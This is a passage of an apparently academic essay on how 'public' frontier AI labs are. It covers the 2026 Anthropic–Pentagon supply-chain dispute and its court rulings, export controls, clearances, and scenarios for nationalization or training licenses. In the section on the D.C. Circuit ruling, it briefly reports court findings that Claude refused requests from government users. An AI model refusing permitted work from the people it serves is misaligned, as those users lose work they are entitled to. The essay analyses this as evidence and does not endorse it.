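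In court, Pentagon lawyers did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access a model once it was installed, and they stopped arguing that the company might shut Claude off in mid-operation. They argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws that Anthropic had introduced on purpose. But the Pentagon tested each new version before use and decided when to install it.

### The California ruling

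Lin (2026), the federal judge in the California case, blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on March 26 but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Her final ruling on August 27 reached the same conclusion.

Lin held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The designation didn't fit the statute either, because Congress wrote that law to stop covert sabotage by adversaries and Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Pentagon also broke its own rules, which required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, not from the official negotiating the contract. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial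 activity.

The ruling is most relevant to publicness where it distinguishes contractual from sovereign power. Courts give government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that officials had acted as a sovereign because they tried to control dealings between private companies and to make an example of Anthropic. This distinction is very similar to Dahl and Lindblom's contrast between markets and political hierarchy, since government uses the market when it stops buying from a company and uses authority when it forbids others to buy.

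Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. The Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during a conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

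Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the September opinion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that using Claude was risky. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation, and that the company had a fair chance to respond. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

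The difference between the statutes explains only part of the conflict. The 2018 law covers "any person", a much broader category than the older law's "adversary", so a company could be a risk under the 2018 law without being one under the older law. The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted and whether it gave Anthropic a fair hearing, and those questions arise under both laws.

The majority's point about refusals is better than the Pentagon's original argument about sabotage, because a model can refuse an order in the field without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But other labs also train their models to refuse some requests, so this doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. In California, the government's lawyers stressed refusals involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic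 helped fix the problem. Michael's "very close" email is also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin's account of the motive fits the evidence better, although the appeals court was right that judges know less than the Pentagon about military risk.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns of uncertainty for every contractor in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

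The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases offer some support for this forecast, but not much. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill would forbid designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

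For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else.

### Why the blacklist threatened more than the contract

Losing the Pentagon contract cost Anthropic very little, but Hegseth's ban would have cost it far more. Anthropic told the California court that it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers, and expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the designation.

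Government's share of a company's revenue, *r*, doesn't capture this threat. Let *q* be the share that comes from private companies that also sell to the military. A government that stops buying puts *r* at risk, but one that can also order its suppliers to stop puts at risk

*r* + *q*

If *r* is 0.3% and *q* is 20%, a hypothetical but not absurd figure, the order is almost 70 times as threatening as losing the contract. This understates the danger, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power and also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

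Lin blocked the ban within a month, so Anthropic's growth in the next quarter came under the court's protection and doesn't show that the ban was harmless. Lin herself gave little weight to financial results from after the block.

The outcome is odd in terms of publicness theory, because the government used a great deal of political authority and ended up with less influence over Claude. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, lost its Pentagon revenue and no longer had to satisfy the Pentagon's contract terms. Excluding a company punishes it for refusing, but also ends the relationship through which officials could have directed it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have kept that relationship by force. He never did, so no court has decided whether the act can compel a lab to sell a model without its usual restrictions.

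### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes. But OpenAI says it has red lines too, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to rule out similar uses, but Anthropic sought prohibitions that would hold whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI's contract ties its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. Days after signing, OpenAI added clearer language on surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says the contract refers to law and policy as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. Because the limits depend on the law, however, OpenAI has little basis for refusing a use that is already lawful.

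OpenAI also kept some technical control. It says that the military can access the models only through the cloud, that OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and that OpenAI employees with clearances help oversee the work. Amodei told employees that the arrangement was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo quoted in the California ruling.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, OpenAI can interfere with a military user more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI while calling Anthropic a possible saboteur. This suggests that officials cared less about a supplier's technical power than about whether it claimed a right to refuse. Michael himself complained that Anthropic's terms went "beyond what is in the law".

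OpenAI's agreement is better evidence of successful political control than Anthropic's punishment. Officials asked for "all lawful uses" and largely got it without an order or a lawsuit. OpenAI may have been willing to agree anyway, but it signed on the day it could see how Anthropic was punished for refusing.

### Export controls

In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Unlike a supply-chain designation, which limits what government and its contractors may buy, an export control limits what a company may sell, even to customers with no connection to government.

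The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports of commercial technology, lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on one company by letter, without issuing a general rule. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which would be a serious problem for a lab with researchers from many countries.

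Officials had considered applying such controls to AI models before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Weights are fairly easy to treat as exports, because someone has to send a copy. Selling access over the internet is harder to classify, because the customer gets answers while the model stays in an American data center. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated remote use of software differently from shipping it.

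The controls did not stop Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters, and by November it was selling a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. Neither fact shows how much foreign business the company lost, or whether it changed its plans to avoid further controls.

Export controls may be a stronger tool than the designation was. The 2018 export law exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic used in California to argue that the Pentagon had acted arbitrarily. A lab could still claim that officials had violated its constitutional rights, but it would have fewer ways to challenge a badly reasoned decision. Export controls can also restrict a company that does no business with government.

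Even so, one set of controls does not make Anthropic a regulated enterprise like an electric utility. It would become one if it needed a license for each new model and officials routinely issued or refused those licenses.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more demanding but less binding. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

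A voluntary promise is weak political control, since a company can break it without breaking the law. But the companies made this one to a government that had blacklisted one lab in February and restricted its exports in June. The easiest test of how voluntary the accord is would be for a company to miss a deadline. If nothing happened, the accord would be little more than a public statement. If the company lost a license or a contract, the promise would have worked much like an order, but without the notice and hearing that the law requires for one.

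The standards due in January matter more than the safety teams, since most of the labs already have people working on safety. An auditor can only check a company against a standard. If the companies write that standard, the audits will add information but little control, but if officials write it, they will have a say in how labs organize their work, even if no statute backs the standard.

### A request to pause research

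The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency also asked them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and had told the government before telling the public.

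In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they were withholding their methods, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The public record doesn't show whether they took these precautions because the agency asked or because publishing a way to break widely used encryption would be reckless.

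By Crow and Bozeman's measure, this request matters more than the Pentagon contracts because it concerned the labs' research agenda. It has a precedent in cryptography. In the late 1970s the NSA worried about academic work in the field, and in 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice. The two labs are in a weaker position to ignore such advice because they also want contracts, clearances and export licenses.

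### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, much the same access as employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

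Outside evaluators such as METR have access comparable to a bank examiner's but lack the examiner's authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. METR can publish a critical report, but a company that disliked it could decline to renew the arrangement. No official chose these evaluators or can direct them, so they add outside scrutiny but no political control.

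Scrutiny is still valuable, because an evaluator inside a lab can learn things that an outside regulator would not know to ask about, and a damaging report could lead customers or Congress to act. In Moulton's terms, these agreements are associative institutions, which may help a lab serve public values without making it more governmental. They would add political control if a law required labs to admit evaluators, or if officials could use the evaluators' findings to stop a release. The auditors under the White House accord are a borderline case, because the companies hire them but the government asked for them.

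### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance. The sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that already has a clearance, must show that the company needs classified information for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then handles most cases.

The company signs a security agreement with the government and lists its owners, directors and senior managers. It must also disclose its foreign ties on a form, including whether foreign investors own 5% or more of any class of its stock, whether it owes money to foreigners, and whether foreign customers supply 30% or more of its revenue. Officials can investigate a "yes" answer, but it does not disqualify the company.

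The senior manager responsible for a cleared company's business, its security officer, its insider-threat official and usually the chair of its board need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors do not need clearances if the board formally excludes them from classified information. Personal clearances are normally for US citizens only. In practice, the government can block someone from running a cleared company by denying that person a clearance. Courts rarely interfere, because in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court left clearance decisions mainly to the executive branch.

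A clearance evidently doesn't protect a company from a political dispute. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when its prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were already in force. The department that granted the clearance later cited those prohibitions as evidence of a security risk.

### From board resolution to voting trust

If the vetting reveals foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the company must remove or mitigate it. The remedy depends mainly on how much power the foreign investor has.

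| Remedy | Usual situation | Effect on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor can't choose a director | The board formally denies the investor access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The investor can have a director but doesn't control the company | The company adds at least one outside director whom the government approves |
| Special security agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Approved outside directors must outnumber the owner's representatives |
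| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | The owner hands its votes to approved US citizens with clearances |
| Voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | The owner transfers its shares to approved trustees, who vote them |

A board resolution is little more than a promise, and the investor keeps its votes. The security control agreement is the mildest remedy that adds a director to the board. That director sits with the company's cleared managers on a committee that oversees the protection of classified information.

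Under a special security agreement, the foreign owner still takes part in running the business but can't outvote the approved directors. The government may have to make a separate finding before the company can see the government's most sensitive information, such as Top Secret material. A proxy agreement or a voting trust usually avoids that step because it removes the owner from nearly all decisions. The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major matters, such as selling the company, merging it or declaring bankruptcy.

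These last two remedies separate income rights from control rights almost completely. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its trustees the power to elect most of the board but no financial stake. However, Anthropic chose its first trustees itself, whereas the government must approve the people who run a voting trust. The government can therefore influence who controls a company without owning any of it.

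But these directors have a narrow job. They must protect classified information, keep the foreign owner from interfering and run the business responsibly. They don't take instructions from the Pentagon about products or prices. A lab under a proxy agreement could still refuse to let the military use its model for surveillance, and its approved directors might well support the refusal. FOCI rules give government much more influence over who governs a company than over what the company decides.

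### What foreign investors in the labs would mean

Foreign money is common in frontier AI. The Japanese company SoftBank held about 11% of OpenAI after completing an investment in December 2025. Anthropic's backers have included state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar. These holdings are large enough to interest security officials, but the labs' unusual share structures limit what the investors can do.

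If the rules applied to OpenAI as a whole, SoftBank's stake would be above the 5% reporting level. But the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, so SoftBank can't use its shares to choose one. On that basis, a board resolution might be enough. Officials could ask for more if SoftBank had influence in other ways, such as through loans or promised future investments that OpenAI couldn't easily replace.

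At Anthropic, the founders and trustees choose the board, so officials would learn more by vetting them than by vetting a foreign fund that bought Class A shares. If a trustee had close ties to a foreign government, officials could reasonably object to that person, even though the trustee owned no part of the company.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes its ownership harder to trace, since brokers hold most listed shares for investors whose names the company may not know. A lab that sells subscriptions around the world could also easily get 30% of its revenue from abroad, which it would have to report even if every shareholder were American.

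The government's power in all these cases depends on how much the lab wants classified work. If a company refuses a remedy, it normally loses its clearance but keeps its other business, so a lab could choose to give up classified work. The threat of losing a clearance would be more serious if the lab also needed one to get something it couldn't buy elsewhere, such as intelligence about foreign hackers trying to steal its models.

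### A cleared unit is not a cleared company

A large company can put its classified work in a subsidiary. The parent must then either hold a clearance at the same level or formally exclude itself from classified information. If it excludes itself, its directors and most of its employees stay outside the clearance system, but the subsidiary must still deal with any foreign control that reaches it through the parent.

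The labs' contracts show both structures. OpenAI's Pentagon award went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, while Anthropic's went to Anthropic PBC, the main company. OpenAI's arrangement shows how a lab could keep most of its business separate, though it doesn't establish which of OpenAI's units have clearances.

Crow and Bozeman's advice to classify laboratories rather than whole companies works well here, because a cleared unit might have government-approved directors, vetted staff and one main customer while its parent company has none of these.

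The separation is harder to maintain for AI than for aircraft. A company can build a secret plane in a locked factory, but a lab usually trains one general model and then adapts it for classified use. The people who made the most important choices about the model may have no clearance, and the cleared unit may do no more than install it and help users. Government control over the cleared unit therefore gives officials little influence over training.

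That would change if the government classified the model itself or the methods for training it. Every researcher who worked on them would need a clearance, and many foreign scientists would have to leave the project. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, under which certain information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. No American law does this for AI in general.

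### Control that leaves no public record

Most of what is known about the Anthropic dispute came out because the company sued. Michael's emails, his memo and the threat to use the Defense Production Act are in the court record. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth said at the February meeting that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If some of them had concerns but kept quiet, no order or ruling would record it.

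Informal pressure is also hard to prove in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. But a company that gives in to pressure has little reason to sue, and people outside the company usually can't show what an official told it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, people claimed that officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. The Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue because they couldn't tie the removals closely enough to the officials' actions.

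Other forms of control are secret. The government doesn't normally publish its FOCI agreements, and a contract for classified work may be classified too. OpenAI has released selected parts of its agreement with the Pentagon, but outsiders can't see how officials and employees apply them. A lab might also have agreed, without disclosing it, to warn an agency before releasing a model or to delay publishing a discovery.

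Published orders and rulings also leave out demands that officials dropped after a lab objected privately. Such demands would mean that labs have more bargaining power than the court cases suggest, while unreported compliance would mean that they are under more political control than they appear to be.

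## What scenarios show about how public a private lab could become

Most forecasts of a government takeover of frontier AI leave the labs' shares in private hands. Since 2024, writers on AI have described mergers under government leadership, defense-style partnerships, projects that get all the best chips, and licenses to train new models. They tend to distinguish these scenarios by who would be in charge. Scoring the scenarios on ownership, funding and political control applies publicness theory to cases that Bozeman, Perry and Rainey did not consider.

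### Two forecasts from 2024

One of the best-known forecasts comes from *IV. The Project* (2024), part of Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would seem to ignore AI until it suddenly "shifts into gear", as it had with Covid and the Second World War. The government would then be "at the helm", and the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned set of notes on the essay, dates this government project to 2027 or 2028, compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed, and says that Aschenbrenner did not mean literal nationalization.

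In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 21, 2026. Most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, unlike most of its political ones. The labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The project could still begin by 2028, though Anthropic's stock market listing in November probably made a merger harder, since the company now has public shareholders to satisfy.

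Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called comparisons with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they pointed out that the industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding. They predicted, without recommending it, that officials would use one policy lever after another as their security worries grew, and would nationalize the labs outright only as a last resort.

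A reply in the comments on *Soft Nationalization* adds that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. For example, it might direct how labs handle cyberweapons or sales to China but care much less about their commercial products. This is close to Bozeman's view that political authority can apply to one of an organization's activities but not another.

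The events of 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. But their forecast was also safer, because almost any new contract, order or rule counts as a step toward soft nationalization, while Aschenbrenner's depends on a clear-cut event, a merger. Government control has not grown steadily. For example, the Trump administration dropped Biden's export rule for model weights in 2025, and Judge Lin struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic in August 2026.

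### Partnerships and centralized projects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. The partners would pool money for computing clusters that almost no company could afford to build alone. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allied countries share the cost, and those that pay more get better access to the technology. Belfield concedes that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

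Belfield thought nationalization very unlikely. The government would have to pay the market price, which could be trillions of dollars, or seize the companies and fight them in court. It also has little recent experience running large enterprises. Companies would be more likely to cooperate willingly in a partnership that let them profit.

The argument about the cost of nationalization depends on share prices staying high. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. A failed lab would be cheap to buy, but the government would still need people who could run it.

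In Belfield's partnership, the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the companies and allies, who could object or leave (what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit). But in a later phase, chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership for a time. A company that left during that period could not buy the chips it needed to stay at the frontier, so its right to leave would be of little use. The companies could therefore lose most of their independence without any change to their contracts or ownership.

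*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government takes increasingly direct control of AI development. It could do this by nationalizing the labs, partnering with them or starting its own project. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried about human extinction, think such a project would be far too dangerous. They would rather build the international capacity to halt AI development.

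They contrast the project with a "Light-Touch" world, in which the labs might resemble defense contractors that operate largely on their own while doing a lot of business with government. Chief executives and boards, rather than officials, would be in charge of AI development. The notes on Aschenbrenner's essay use the same comparison for a project led by the government. It fits both scenarios because "defense contractor" describes a company's ownership and funding, but not how much control officials have over it. The Special Operations Research Office, for example, remained a contractor after the Pentagon increased its control over the office in 1965.

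Barnett and Scher also ask how a partnership might turn into full nationalization. It might begin as a way to keep the American lead in AI, and officials might take it over once they want a decisive military advantage. The government could probably afford this. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. The same share of today's roughly $30 trillion economy would be about $150 billion a year, nearly twice the annual cost of Anthropic's compute commitments if they were spread over ten years.

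*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. Its recommendations include internal audits, a protected way for staff to dissent, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. These proposals imply that even a project under direct government control might serve the public badly without further checks. Such a project would be very public in the empirical sense, but its normative publicness would depend on how well the checks worked.

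### How a monopoly of compute could resemble nationalization

Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how the government could achieve much of what nationalization would without taking any shares. The Defense Production Act lets the president control how materials, services and facilities are distributed, as well as require companies to fill government orders. Officials might use these powers to direct the most advanced chips and data centers to a government project, leaving too few for anyone else to train a frontier model.

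The government would not need to control every chip. Let *K* be the number of chips needed to train a frontier model, and let *M* be the largest number that any private lab can assemble. Private training at the frontier becomes impossible when

*M* < *K*

Suppose *K* is 200,000 and no private lab can get more than 50,000 chips. A hundred labs could then own five million chips between them, but no single lab could train a frontier model.

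The legal basis for this is doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act allows it, but notes disagreement over whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the act more narrowly, as a way to make companies fill government orders before others. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, points out that the government has used the act to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic and to build up supplies of strategic minerals, usually by making the work profitable. Neither case is much of a precedent for shutting private companies out of an industry's most important activity. But the blogger also observes that labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, and that the act is good at redirecting physical assets such as their land, gas turbines and grid capacity.

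A monopoly might also be incomplete. Labs could spread one training run across several smaller data centers, although this is slower. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Better algorithms would reduce *K*, so officials would have to keep lowering the number of chips a private company could have. And unless the government took over existing data centers, Anthropic could go on using the 220,000 chips it rents in Memphis until they became obsolete.

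If it worked, a compute monopoly would give the government as much control as nationalization over whether a lab trains a frontier model. The lab could still sell its existing models, choose its directors and pay dividends, all of which a government owner could stop or take over. The government would not automatically get the lab's researchers or model weights. In publicness terms, political control would increase greatly while ownership stayed the same, and funding would change only if the government paid the lab to join its project.

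### The power to block training

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed giving the government more direct power over training. In June 2026, he called for mandatory tests of whether models pose risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged governments and companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines what a law might contain.

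Under this outline, the government could block a model's release and "internal frontier training/deployments" if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the CEO's condition that such decisions follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has good reason to want this, since it learned the factual basis for its supply-chain designation only after suing.

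Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, which would make a lab wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These voluntary delays don't make Anthropic any more public in the empirical sense, because no official can enforce them. A legally required wait would make it more public, even if Anthropic's behavior stayed the same.

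Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. That charge is more persuasive against testing requirements, which a rich company can easily afford, than against giving officials the power to stop training. Officials would be most likely to use that power on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

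Before Amodei's essay, Belfield had suggested that regulators might eventually approve individual training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Only companies that accepted oversight could accumulate the chips needed for frontier training, so such a license would be easier to enforce than an ordinary rule.

Bills now before Congress would give the government some control over private labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside labs and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center,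 limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into developing them. It comes closest to requiring a license to train models, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. A public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

Officials know more when they license a model's release than when they license its training, because before a release they can test the finished model. Before training, they have to estimate what it will be able to do, often from the amount of compute, and Belfield notes that developers often discover a system's abilities only after training it. But a release license may come too late. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. They suggest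 a milder arrangement than licensing, in which labs tell officials about these systems in return for energy and help with security.

Any of these powers would also require enough skilled officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and a company can release its model if CAISI misses a deadline. An understaffed agency could miss those deadlines, allowing companies to release models before it had finished evaluating them. If the law instead made companies wait for an answer, an understaffed agency would delay every new model, including safe ones.

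### Five arrangements on three scales

The scale below runs from 0 to 4 on each dimension. Ownership means the government's share of the stock, so any special votes or vetoes count as political control. Funding includes subsidies as well as sales. The cutoffs are arbitrary, and the scores and weights that follow are illustrative.

| Score | Ownership | Funding | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
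| 0 | None | Under 5% | Only the laws that apply to all companies |
| 1 | Under 25% | 5% to under 25% | Occasional orders and requests |
| 2 | 25% to 50% | 25% to under 50% | Standing conditions on much of the lab's work |
| 3 | Over 50% | 50% to under 90% | Standing power over who runs the lab, or over something it can't replace |
| 4 | 100% | 90% or more | No frontier training without permission, or direct command |

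| Arrangement | Ownership | Funding | Control | Total | Total with control tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab as it stands | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A lab living half on defense contracts | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| A cleared lab on federal compute | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| A lab with a small public stake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A lab that needs a license to train | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The lab as it stands is based on OpenAI and Anthropic. The government owns no shares in either and supplies very little of their revenue, so they score 0 on ownership and funding. They score 1 on control because government orders have concerned particular products and customers, and the White House accord is voluntary. The control score may be too low. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releases. If labs already routinely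 seek approval for each new model, 2 would be a fairer score.

A lab that got half its revenue from the military would just reach 3 on funding. It would score 2 on control because contract terms would govern much of its work, though it could still refuse new terms and decide what to sell to other customers. All its shares would remain privately owned.

The cleared lab also has only private shareholders. Suppose the government supplies half of its compute for free. In the earlier calculation for Anthropic, that came to 37% of the company's total resources, which scores 2 on funding. The lab scores 3 on control because officials could deny its chief executive a clearance or take back the machines during a training run. It doesn't score 4, because it could still train a model on private machines without asking anyone.

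A 5% public stake, like the one OpenAI reportedly discussed, would raise the lab's ownership score to 1. Donated shares bring in no money, so the funding score would stay at 0. If the stake carried as few powers as the government's stake in Intel, the control score would stay at 1. A Council on Foreign Relations article argues that people should see the Trump administration's market interventions as a single evolving pattern. A president who held the shares might well press the lab in other ways, and that pressure would count toward the control score when it occurred.

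The licensed lab has private owners and private customers, so it scores 0 on both ownership and funding. It scores 4 on control because it can't do its most important work without permission. A project that officials ran themselves would also score 4, although they would choose what to build as well as what to forbid. A finer scale would separate the two cases.

### Why a single total misleads

If all dimensions have equal weight, the contract lab scores as more public than the licensed lab, by 5 to 4. If control counts three times as much as the other dimensions, the licensed lab scores higher, by 12 to 9, even though neither lab has changed.

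More generally, let *f* be the weight on funding and *c* the weight on control. Neither lab has any public ownership, so that weight doesn't matter here. The licensed lab ranks higher when

4*c* > 3*f* + 2*c*

which simplifies to *c* > 1.5*f*. Anyone who thinks control matters more than one and a half times as much as funding will call the licensed lab more public. Publicness theory offers no reason to choose a weight on one side of that line.

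The cutoffs can matter as much as the weights. If the contract lab's government revenue fell from 50% to 49%, its funding score would drop to 2 and the two labs would tie at 4. Adding the scores also assumes that each step on a scale is the same size, but moving from occasional orders to standing conditions may change a lab much more than moving from no government revenue to 5%.

Equal totals can hide large differences too. The contract lab and the cleared lab both score 5, but officials could cripple only the cleared lab by reclaiming government computers. Belfield's own comparison ranks private, national and allied projects from 1 (best) to 3 on seven properties, such as safety and feasibility. It does not add up the ranks, but if it did, the private and national projects would tie at 16, even though their ranks differ on all seven properties.

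### Who answers to the public, who can leave and who depends on whom

The licensed lab would have the clearest line of accountability, at least if the law included Amodei's condition. A regulator would have to give reasons for refusing a license, a judge could review those reasons, and Congress could question the regulator. Voters could follow this process, though they would have no say in who ran the company. The public would have to rely on Congress and the officials who supervise the contracts to oversee the contract lab, and secrecy would hide much of its work. Nieburg's warning about public power without public accountability applies most directly to this lab. The cleared lab would be even harder to follow, since the government rarely publishes its agreements on foreign ownership. A small government stake would make officials answerable for how they used the shares, but they could truthfully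 say they didn't run the company. A lab as it stands answers mainly to its founders, trustees or foundation, and officials answer in court for the orders they give it.

A lab can leave most easily under the present arrangement, as Anthropic and the Pentagon showed when they parted in 2026. The contract lab could also leave, but it would lose half its revenue. The cleared lab would lose half its compute, perhaps before finishing a model. A licensed lab could leave only by giving up frontier training or moving abroad, where American export controls might still affect its supply of chips. If the government held a small stake, it could sell at any time, but the lab could not force a sale.

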